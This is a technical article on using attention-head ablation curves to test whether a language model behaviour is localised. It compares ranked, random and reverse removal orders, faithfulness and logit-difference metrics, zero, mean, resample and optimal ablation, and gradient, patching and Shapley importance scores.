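# Head-ablation curves as a test of circuit localisation: ranked, random and reverse removal orders

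## Attention heads, ablation and what localisation means

A head-ablation curve plots a transformer's performance on a task against the number of attention heads researchers have switched off. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models, and attention heads are the parallel units in each layer that move information from one position in a text to another. A small model may have over a hundred heads and a large one several thousand.

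Engineers use head-ablation curves to find out how many heads they can remove to make a model faster. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use them to find out where in a network an ability is located. If a model with a thousand heads loses an ability after ten chosen heads are removed, the ability may depend on those ten in particular, or the model might have lost it after the removal of any ten. Only curves for other removal orders can rule out the second explanation.

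Most examples here use one task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary". This sentence comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. The task goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied it in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The paper measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name (here "Mary") minus its raw score for the other name ("John"). Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

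### What a head adds, and how to switch it off

A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and its layers then add to that list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. First come the attention heads, side by side. Then comes an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block that processes each position separately and moves nothing between positions. If $x$ is the running total on entering a layer with $H$ heads, and $h_i(x)$ is what head $i$ adds, then

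$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{i=1}^{H} h_i(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

This leaves out normalisation and constant terms, as is usual. Textbooks tend to describe the heads' results as stacked and multiplied by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent to a sum with one term per head.

To compute each term, the head extracts a vector from every position it can attend to, averages those vectors using weights that set how much each position counts (the attention pattern), and adds a transformed version of the average to the running total at the current position. In the Mary sentence, a few late heads in GPT-2 small put most of their weight on "Mary" at the final "to", and what they add to the running total raises the score of "Mary" as the next word.

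Because the heads enter as a sum, switching one off is easy to write down. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a mask variable $\xi_i$ in front of each head:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{i=1}^{H} \xi_i \, h_i(x), \qquad \xi_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

When every $\xi_i$ is 1, this is the original model. Setting one of them to 0 removes that head's contribution without changing the model's weights. The other heads in the same layer are unaffected because they all take the same input $x$. Later layers receive a different total, and their response can worsen the damage or compensate for it. The damage from removing two heads therefore need not equal the sum of the damages from removing each alone, so single-head effects may not predict a removal curve.

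Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and seeing what changes. In the running task, one might ablate a head that copies "Mary" forward and measure how much the margin over "John" shrinks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) likens the procedure to a genetic knockout, in which a biologist disables a gene to learn what it does. The replacement can be zero (as in the mask above), an average, or the head's output on another sentence, and the choice affects the curve.

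A circuit is a subset of the model's components, or of the connections between them, proposed as the mechanism for a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one for the Mary task with 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Some of the heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output. With all the heads outside the circuit ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The circuit includes 18% of the heads but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs, because it uses each head only at particular positions in the sentence. The ablation left the MLPs intact, although the model cannot do the task at all when every MLP after the first layer is ablated. Head ablation can therefore locate a behaviour among the heads, but it gives no information about the rest of the model.

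An importance score is a number that estimates how much the behaviour depends on a given head. The most direct score is the drop in the Mary-over-John margin when only that head is ablated, which takes 144 evaluations in GPT-2 small, one per head. Other estimates take less compute, and some scores measure something else, such as the size of a head's weights.

### Two claims in one word

A behaviour is localised if it depends on a small, identifiable part of the model. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) call the general view that language models carry out their abilities through small subnetworks the "circuit hypothesis". When the parts are heads and the evidence is a removal curve, people tend to conflate two claims.

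Localisation involves two claims. The first is that a few heads in the model account for most of the effect. If $P(S)$ is performance after removing a set of heads $S$, this means that for some small set $S$, $P(S)$ is far below what is typical for sets of that size. The second is that the heads ranked highest by the score form such a set.

If the claim about the score is true, the claim about the model is true too, but the reverse does not hold. When removing the top-ranked heads does far more damage than removing random ones, the result supports both claims. When it does not, the behaviour may be spread across many heads, or it may sit in a few heads that this score missed, and the curve alone is not enough to determine which.

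Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of the second possibility in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*. Their task was to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, and they ranked all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B in several ways. One score measured how much a head's normal output, inserted into a run on a scrambled prompt, raised the probability of the right answer. Removing heads in that order took accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% chance level within 125 heads, or 2.4% of the total. Another score measured how closely a head's activity resembled EEG recordings of people doing the same puzzles. When heads were removed in that order, accuracy stayed close to the random-removal curve. Someone with only the EEG-based ranking could easily have concluded that no small group of heads mattered much.

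Sometimes the claim about the model seems to fail. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablates heads one at a time in models that answer questions about pictures, and concludes that many heads share the work of carrying information from image to text. One-at-a-time results alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), points out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. The 2025 paper addresses this problem by ablating many heads together.

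Localisation also comes in degrees. Shi and colleagues first tested the Mary circuit against a strict standard, under which knocking out the circuit should leave performance unrelated to the intact model's. The circuit failed because some of the information relevant to the task survived elsewhere. It passed a milder test, in which knocking it out had to do more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size in at least 90% of cases. Comparing a ranked removal curve with random ones is much closer to the milder test.

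Neither claim rules out other heads that could do the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that much circuit research assumes, without saying so, that each ability has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. They searched GPT-2 for a second Mary circuit while penalising any overlap with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both, yet each reached 100% accuracy with all other connections set to zero. These figures count connections between components, so the same heads may well appear in both circuits. Still, they are a good reason to read "the behaviour depends on these heads" as a statement about what happens when those heads are removed, which leaves open what else the model could use to do the task.

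### The test, and why it needs more than one curve

Researchers score every attention head, then remove heads from the highest score to the lowest, measuring task performance along the way. They repeat the removal in shuffled orders, enough times to get an average and a spread, and once more with the ranking reversed. If the score has picked out heads that matter, the ranked curve falls well before the shuffled curves, and the reversed curve falls well after them. Researchers use a ranking because 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test.

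A made-up model shows the shapes to expect. Suppose it has ten heads and can do the task only while two of them, A and B, are both present. A perfect score ranks A and B at the top. The share of the behaviour that survives is then:

| Heads removed | Most important first | Random order (average) | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
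| 5 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If five of the ten heads could each do the whole task alone, the model would still perform the task after losing five heads at random in 251 cases out of 252, since only one choice of five removes every capable head. Removing the lower-ranked half would therefore almost certainly cause no loss, even if the ranking were worthless. A single ranked curve that shows no loss is weak evidence for the ranking, because a model with spare capacity can lose many heads in any order and still perform.

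Real models can have a lot of spare capacity. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) removed a random half of the 144 heads in BERT, an older language model, and accuracy fell by less than 1% on average over four language tasks. However, they trained the model further after each removal, so the result depends on what the remaining heads could learn as well as what they could already do.

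Removing heads can do much more damage without retraining. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's heads and tested it on the Mary task, where guessing between the two names gives 50%. The intact model scored 94.8%. It scored 36.4% when the removed heads were chosen at random and 51.4% when they were chosen by smallest weights. They used a single random seed, so the gap between those two scores may not mean much, but both are far below the intact model's. On this task, GPT-2 tolerated much less head removal than BERT did after retraining. How many heads a model can lose, in any order, depends on the model, the task and whether it is retrained, so the random curves have to come from the same set-up as the ranked one.

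### Two meanings of "importance-ordered"

Papers use "importance-ordered" or "by importance" for either of two opposite removal orders. Pruning papers, which aim to shrink a model, remove the least important heads first. Michel and colleagues did this, and so did *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), which prunes GPT-2. With a good ranking, performance then stays high until many heads have been removed.

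Circuit papers often remove the highest-ranked heads first, whereas pruning papers start with the lowest-ranked. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed the top 1% to 20% of heads in each of two rankings to see which kind of head a model relies on to learn a task from examples in its prompt. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) removes the top $k$ heads for every $k$ up to half the model's heads and compares the result with five random selections. When the top heads go first, a good ranking makes performance fall early. A curve that stays flat over the first fifth of the heads would therefore be a good result in a pruning paper but a worrying one in a circuit paper. So the reverse order that one kind of paper might add as a control is the order the other plots as its main result.

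The direction also affects where on the curve a good ranking can be distinguished from random removal. In the pruning direction, the early steps remove heads that hardly matter, and random removal may do no harm at that stage either. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* found that random pruning sometimes did better than its ranking until about 12% of heads had been removed, and consistently did worse after that. In the circuit direction, the first few steps are the most informative.

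Removing the top $k$ heads tests whether the model needs them, while removing all the others tests whether those $k$ are enough by themselves. A least-important-first curve reaches this second condition $k$ heads before its end. The two tests can give different results. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. Each circuit is enough by itself, but the model can also do the task without it. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all of the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying the name before began to do so.

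## Choosing the metric and the way heads are removed

A removal curve depends on how researchers measure performance, what they substitute for each removed head, and after how many removals they take each measurement. These choices can turn a steep curve into a flat one even when the model and the ranking stay the same.

### From a raw score to a share of the behaviour

Raw scores are hard to compare across models. A margin of 2 between "Mary" and "John" could be most of one model's margin and a small part of another's. Researchers therefore often convert the score to faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a set of components recovers. Mueller and colleagues define it as

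$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the score with only the components in $C$ working, $m(\text{full})$ is the intact model's score, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. Suppose the intact model has a margin of 3.0, the model with every head ablated has 0.5, and ten heads by themselves give 2.5. Then $f = (2.5 - 0.5)/(3.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$. On a removal curve, $C$ is the set of heads still in place, so the curve starts at 1 and ends at 0 in any order.

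The curve ends at 0 only if the zero point is set by ablating exactly the components that the experiment removes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sets its zero point by ablating all heads and all MLP neurons, but its test of a circuit ablates only MLP neurons in the later layers. An empty circuit could therefore score above 0. For a head-removal curve, the matching baseline has all the heads ablated and the MLPs intact. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the Mary circuit has no baseline, because they divided the ablated model's margin by the intact model's. In the example above, their method would give 83% instead of 80%.

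Faithfulness can go above 1. If the ten heads gave a margin of 3.5, $f$ would be 1.2, which can happen when some of the removed heads had been lowering the margin. GPT-2 small has such heads in the Mary task, called Negative Name Mover Heads. Faithfulness can also go below 0. A margin of 0.2 would give −0.12, meaning the surviving heads do worse than no heads. Mueller and colleagues point out that people use faithfulness for two different goals. Someone looking for the components that help with a task would prefer 1.2 to 1, while someone trying to explain what the model does would count 1.2 as just as much of an error as 0.8. The benchmark summarises the curve separately for each goal.

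The normalised score $f$ is unstable when its denominator, the gap between the intact and fully ablated models' scores, is small. If the intact model scores 0.6 and the fully ablated one 0.5, a chance variation of 0.05 in $m(C)$ moves $f$ by 0.5. A model that can barely do the task will therefore produce a jagged curve, so plotting its raw scores is safer.

The same thing happens with single prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, computed a percentage for each sentence in the Mary task and got a few values in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging these percentages also gave a much higher figure than averaging the margins first and dividing once. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first, as does *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which is more stable.

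### Accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence

Accuracy is the easiest metric to understand, but it changes only when the model's top answer changes. GPT-2 small's average margin of 3.56 in the Mary task makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). Halving the margin would still leave "Mary" about six times as likely, so accuracy might hardly change.

Accuracy can distort the shape of an ablation curve. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on every prompt, and eight heads each contribute 0.5 of it. As researchers remove the heads, the logit difference falls in a straight line, which correctly shows that the heads contribute equally. Accuracy stays at 100% for the first seven removals and collapses at the eighth, so someone who saw only the accuracy curve could conclude that the last head produced the whole effect.

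Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on two tasks where accuracy is a poor measure of damage. The model scored 99.5% on copying a repeated sequence of words, so only large damage would show up in accuracy, and 0.0% on simple sums, so no damage would. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on sums. Removing one of the five top-ranked heads lowered it by 0.41 on average on new copying prompts, and by about 0.27 on the sums, where accuracy could not fall.

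The logit difference has the same advantage, and each head's direct contribution to it is roughly one term in a sum, because the model computes logits from the final residual stream by a step that is linear apart from normalisation. Probabilities are less convenient because they flatten out near 0 and 1.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference partly for this reason. They changed the second "John" in sentences like the running example to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and then restored one head's original output at a time. They flagged a head if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They flagged one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads when they used probability as the metric, and both when they used the logit difference. A likely reason is that the original answer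 already had a low probability on the changed sentence, so a harmful head could not lower it much further.

The weakness of the logit difference is that it compares only two words. If removing some heads lowers the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally, the margin stays the same, even if the model now continues the sentence with "the". KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence would detect this, since it compares the probabilities of all possible next words $w$:

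$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{full}} \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_w P_{\text{full}}(w) \log \frac{P_{\text{full}}(w)}{P_C(w)}.$$

KL divergence is 0 when the ablated model gives the same probabilities as the intact one, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures it at the last position of the prompt. KL divergence ignores which answer is right, so an ablation that improves the model's answers still counts as damage. Substituting it into the faithfulness formula gives $f = 1 - D(C)/D(\varnothing)$, which cannot exceed 1.

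The logit difference is usually the best main metric for a task with one right answer and one obvious wrong one. If there is no obvious wrong answer, the log-probability of the right answer can replace the logit difference. Accuracy is worth plotting next to either metric because it shows whether the model can still do the task.

### Keeping some heads means removing the rest

Let $N$ be the number of heads and $T_k$ the $k$ highest-ranked. Keeping only $T_k$ is the same experiment as removing the bottom $N - k$ heads (in GPT-2 small, keeping 26 means removing 118), so two removal curves cover both questions about the top $k$ heads, for every $k$:

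| Question | Heads in place | Where to read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the top $k$ heads enough? | $T_k$ | Least-important-first curve, after $N - k$ removals |
| Does the model need them? | All except $T_k$ | Most-important-first curve, after $k$ removals |

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls the first result faithfulness and the second completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

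Keeping a set of heads is equivalent to removing the rest only if both use the same replacement values and leave the same other parts of the model alone. Some experiments that seem to "keep" a set of heads meet neither condition. They run the model on a different sentence and insert the chosen heads' outputs from the original one, so the MLPs and all the other heads start from the wrong sentence. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this denoising and the removal version noising.

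Their example shows that removing heads and restoring them can give very different results. If a behaviour needs both head A and head B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back fully. Each test can therefore miss heads that the other finds. Removal curves are noising experiments, so a curve made by restoring heads is not a substitute for one.

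### What to put in a removed head's place

The first check is whether the code removes the intended head. Most code uses the stacked form of a layer, in which one large matrix (the output projection) mixes the heads' results into the running total. Zeroing one head's slice of the stack before this matrix removes that head, but zeroing a slice of the same size after it removes part of every head's contribution. Huang found existing code that zeroes the slice after the matrix. On the copying task, this code's importance scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

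The next choice is the replacement value. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output on prompt $x$ into an average and a deviation:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

As a simplified case, suppose a head outputs a single number, 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John", equally often. Then $\mu$ is 10 and $\delta$ is +1 or −1. The four main methods replace this output as follows:

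| Method | Replacement | In the example | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | Average output over a set of prompts | 10 | Whatever those prompts have in common |
| Resample | Output on another prompt | 9 or 11 | The common part, plus the other prompt's signal |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Found by search | Nothing specific to the current prompt |

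Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0 and lets the later layers run as usual. This removes both the signal and the constant 10. During training, the later layers always received something close to 10 from this head, so 0 is far outside the range they were trained on. They may fail for that reason, even if the difference between 9 and 11 had no effect on the answer.

For mean ablation, researchers average a head's output over a set of reference prompts and substitute that average for the head's output on the test prompt. The result depends heavily on the reference prompts. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, so the average still contained the information that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues therefore choose the method according to what the circuit should include. Zero ablation fits if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a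 name at all, and mean ablation fits if it should include only what picks the right name. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation but acknowledges objections from earlier work, including that mean ablation can also take the model outside its normal range, since the average may be a value the head never outputs.

Resample ablation inserts the head's output on one other prompt, so the value is always one the head really produces. But it can add false information. On a "Mary" prompt, for example, a 9 is evidence for "John". In a test described by Miller and colleagues, the model Pythia-2.8B had to say which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resampling left it at 0%, because the replacement prompt was always about an athlete from a different sport. Heimersheim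 and Nanda still generally prefer resample ablation to zero and mean ablation, because a well-chosen second prompt changes only the feature under study.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces optimal ablation, which tries to separate two kinds of damage. Removing a head's output deletes information, and the value inserted in its place may also mislead the rest of the model, which the paper calls spoofing. Optimal ablation replaces the output with a constant. The constant starts at the head's average output and is adjusted by gradient descent until the ablated model's outputs are as close as possible to the intact model's, averaged over many prompts. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about the current one. If another prompt-independent replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

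On the Mary task, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component. Mean ablation caused 33.0% as much, and resampling 17.7%. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured under zero ablation was a side effect of replacing the component's output with zero.

However, optimal ablation takes a lot of compute for removal curves. The best constant for one head depends on which others have been removed, so researchers would have to repeat the search at every point of every curve, including all the random ones. The constants are also fitted to the task, so they might improve performance on it in a general way, for example by making names more likely.

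### How much the ablation method changes the result

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation set-up. They re-tested the Mary circuit with different settings. The original score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score. Cutting connections between components, instead of ablating whole heads, raised the median well above 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%. Even when they used only mean ablation, the score rose steadily as they averaged over more reference sentences.

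Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so the right answer was known. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt of a given length. Resampling preserves that information, so the connection can be left out of the circuit, but zero ablation destroys it, so the connection must be included. Three search algorithms based on resampling had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit in this model and a similar one. Once Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the correct circuit too, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly. This is a good reason to score the heads for a removal curve with the same kind of ablation that later removes them.

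Similar problems have appeared in larger models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampling to find circuits for a task in which models complete a Python function's documentation. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

The ablation method can also change which heads look important. As a reference, Li and Janson measured the damage from replacing a component's output with its output on the same sentence with random names. Across heads and MLP blocks, the ranking from mean ablation had a correlation of 0.825 with this reference, while the ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of only 0.590. In a pilot test on a small reasoning model, Park and colleagues found that mean ablation lowered a maths score from about 60 to about 50 both for five "reasoning" heads and for five heads from the original model's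 circuit. Because this did not distinguish the two groups, they chose zero ablation as a harsher test. Zero ablation is reasonable for testing what happens when the heads are completely off, but a larger gap between the groups could be partly a side effect of setting the outputs to zero.

Other studies found close agreement between zero and mean ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between accuracy losses under the two methods across five models and six tasks. In the two Gemma models, however, MLP blocks made up over 90% of the circuits from one of their two scoring methods, so the result is only partly evidence about heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation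 and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference within the variation between runs.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that had learned from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Removing the relevant heads by zero ablation, mean ablation or a third method always reduced accuracy on this rule to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary sums to 100%. Both figures are at the limits of the scale, so the methods could have done different amounts of damage and still produced the same accuracies.

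These findings may not conflict. *Circuit Condensation* reports a pattern consistent with greater sensitivity to the ablation method as more connections are ablated. Five heads are a tiny fraction of those in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas a removal curve eventually removes every head. Zero and mean ablation may therefore give similar results at the start of a curve and different results later. Plotting the ranked and random curves with both methods would help, because a gap between the curves is more trustworthy if it appears with both.

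### Token positions and head counts

A head works at every position in the prompt, and researchers can remove it at all of them or only at some. Removing heads everywhere is the natural choice for a ranking of whole heads. Removing them only at selected positions tests a narrower claim and can give quite different results. When Miller and colleagues kept each component of a circuit for the Python documentation task only at its listed positions, scores changed a lot. They took the low scores as a sign that important computation was happening at other positions.

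Mean ablation is more complicated because a head's average output varies by position. Li and Subramani compute a separate average for each position, using only the prompts long enough to reach it. This works well when all the prompts follow one template, so that the tenth token, for example, plays the same role in each. Tokens at the same position rarely share a role in open-ended maths problems, and Park and colleagues give this as one reason their mean ablations were uninformative.

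The last choice is how many heads to remove between measurements. Measuring after every removal in GPT-2 small would take 143 evaluations per order, not counting the two ends, or 14,300 for 100 random orders. Most of these measurements would add little, since a good ranking puts the largest changes near the top. Mueller and colleagues measure circuits that keep 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and so on, up to 100% of a model's connections. With 144 heads, the first three percentages would each be less than one head, so a head curve needs its own grid, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24, 36, 54, 72, 108 and 144. This grid cuts the 14,300 evaluations to 1,300.

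That grid suits the most-important-first order. In the least-important-first order, the most important heads are removed last, so the closely spaced points belong at the other end, at 140, 141, 142 and 143 removals. Each random curve needs measurements at the same counts as its ranked curve. If the points are too far apart, a sudden collapse between 36 and 72 removals will look like a gentle slope.

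## Ranking the heads

A removal order comes from an importance score. Researchers can compute this score in many ways, some of which take a few passes through the model and others days of computing. The same head can rank near the top under one method and near the bottom under another.

### Removing one head at a time

The most direct score for head $i$ is the drop in performance when it alone is ablated, $P(\varnothing) - P(\{i\})$, where $P(S)$ is again performance after removing the set $S$. This score takes one evaluation per head, works with any metric and any ablation method, and involves no approximation.

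A weakness of ranking heads by removing them one at a time is that most of the effects are tiny. In a translation model, Michel and colleagues individually removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and half of those improved it. The order of the other 88 heads may be mostly chance. The ranking also misses heads whose function other heads take over when they are removed. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, an order based on gradients preserved performance better than the one-at-a-time order did.

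### The gradient score

Michel and colleagues' gradient score avoids removing heads altogether. It uses the mask variable $\xi_i$, which is 1 when head $i$ is on, and measures how sensitive the model's loss $L$ (its error on a prompt $x$) is to a small change in that variable:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_i}\right|.$$

The mask multiplies the head's output $h_i(x)$, so the chain rule turns this into

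$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|h_i(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial h_i(x)}\right|.$$

A head scores high if its output is large in directions that affect the loss. Scoring every head takes one forward pass and one backward pass (the step that computes gradients in training) per prompt.

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative derivatives from cancelling out across prompts. Suppose the derivative for a head is +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half. The plain average is 0, the same as for a head that does nothing, while the average of the absolute values is 2. However, the score no longer shows whether a head helps or hurts.

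Michel and colleagues also divided each score by the $\ell_2$ norm of the scores in its layer (the square root of the sum of their squares), as earlier pruning work recommended. This can hide real differences between layers. If the two heads in one layer score 0.4 and 0.3, and the two in another score 0.04 and 0.03, both pairs become 0.8 and 0.6. A layer that hardly matters could then supply some of the top-ranked heads, which is a serious problem for a localisation test. A curve from the raw scores is worth plotting as well.

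The score also measures the slope of the loss at $\xi_i = 1$, whereas ablation sets the mask to 0. If the loss does not change linearly between the two, the score can misestimate the effect of ablation.

### Activation patching and its approximations

The gradient score approximates zero ablation. For curves that use resample ablation, the matching score is activation patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on a second prompt and records the change in the model's output. This takes one run per head for each pair of prompts, which is practical for heads but not for much smaller components such as neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B.

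Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient. If $x'$ is the second prompt, the estimated change in loss is

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \left(h_i(x') - h_i(x)\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial h_i(x)}.$$

Computing this estimate for all heads takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If $h_i(x')$ is set to zero, the average of $|\hat{\Delta}_i|$ is Michel and colleagues' score before normalisation.

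Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturation. If a later head puts 99% of its attention on one word, a tiny change to its input may leave that figure at 99%, so the gradient is close to zero even though a full replacement might halve that attention. The second is cancellation. Suppose replacing a head's output raises the loss by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, a net increase of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues suggest corrections for both problems and use the estimates only to shortlist components, which they then check with activation patching.

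In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a GPT-2 head that detects the repeated name in the Mary task. It ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Removing heads in attribution-patching order, most important first, would therefore remove it 20 steps late. They add a second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the head's output and $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes. This takes one more backward pass and moves the head up to 12th. If the extra term is large compared with the first estimate, the first estimate is unreliable. Across the models and tasks they tested, Kendall's rank correlation between the attribution and activation patching orders ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

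Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply them to connections between components. For a whole head, the equivalent formula is

$$\left(h_i(x') - h_i(x)\right)^{\top}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial h_i},$$

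where $z$ and $z'$ are the lists of numbers that represent the words of the two prompts. They used $m = 5$, so the method needs five gradients instead of one. It also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. On the original prompt, the divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and plain attribution patching would score every head 0.

In GPT-2 small, circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. On the Mary task, however, both were less faithful than circuits from activation patching. With the logit difference as the metric, circuits from activation patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from the two gradient methods levelled off at 0.6. The model has only 144 heads, so there is little reason to approximate activation patching instead of running it.

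### Scores that take other heads into account

All the scores so far change one head while the rest of the model stays intact. A removal curve soon leaves that situation behind. Shapley values, from game theory, average a head's contribution over every order in which one could add the heads to an empty model:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\left[V(B_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - V(B_{\pi,i})\right].$$

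Here $N$ is the number of heads, $B_{\pi,i}$ is the set of heads before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $V$ is performance with only those heads in place, minus performance with none. If either of two heads can do the whole task, removing one at a time gives both a score of 0. Each has a Shapley value of 0.5, because it comes before the other in half of the orders.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a result for every subset of heads, so researchers sample random removal orders instead. To save time, Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, cut each order short once fewer than half of the heads remained, and stopped sampling a head once it was probably not harmful. The second shortcut suits their aim of finding harmful heads, but it works less well for a most-important-first curve because the most helpful heads get the roughest estimates.

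Held and Yang ranked the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model, by Shapley value and removed the lowest-ranked first, without retraining. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged over all levels of removal was 5.8 points higher than with random orders and 0.6 points higher than with a gradient-based ranking. The largest gap came with 44% of the heads left, where the Shapley order was 12.2 points ahead of the gradient order and 20.9 ahead of random. Once more than 80% of the heads were removed, the gradient order was better, but neither was much above chance. The Shapley values took about 100 times as much compute as the gradient scores, which is a lot for an average gain of 0.6 points. More recently, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* used a pairwise approximation to rank all 704 heads of TinyLlama.

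*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranks heads by removing them in groups. It removes about 5% of a model's 1,152 heads at random, measures performance, and repeats this 200 times. A regression then estimates how much each head contributed to the drops in performance. This takes fewer evaluations than removing heads one at a time, but each head is removed in only about ten runs, so small effects are hard to detect. The regression also assumes that the effects add up, which the paper treats as a convenience for ranking, without claiming that heads act independently.

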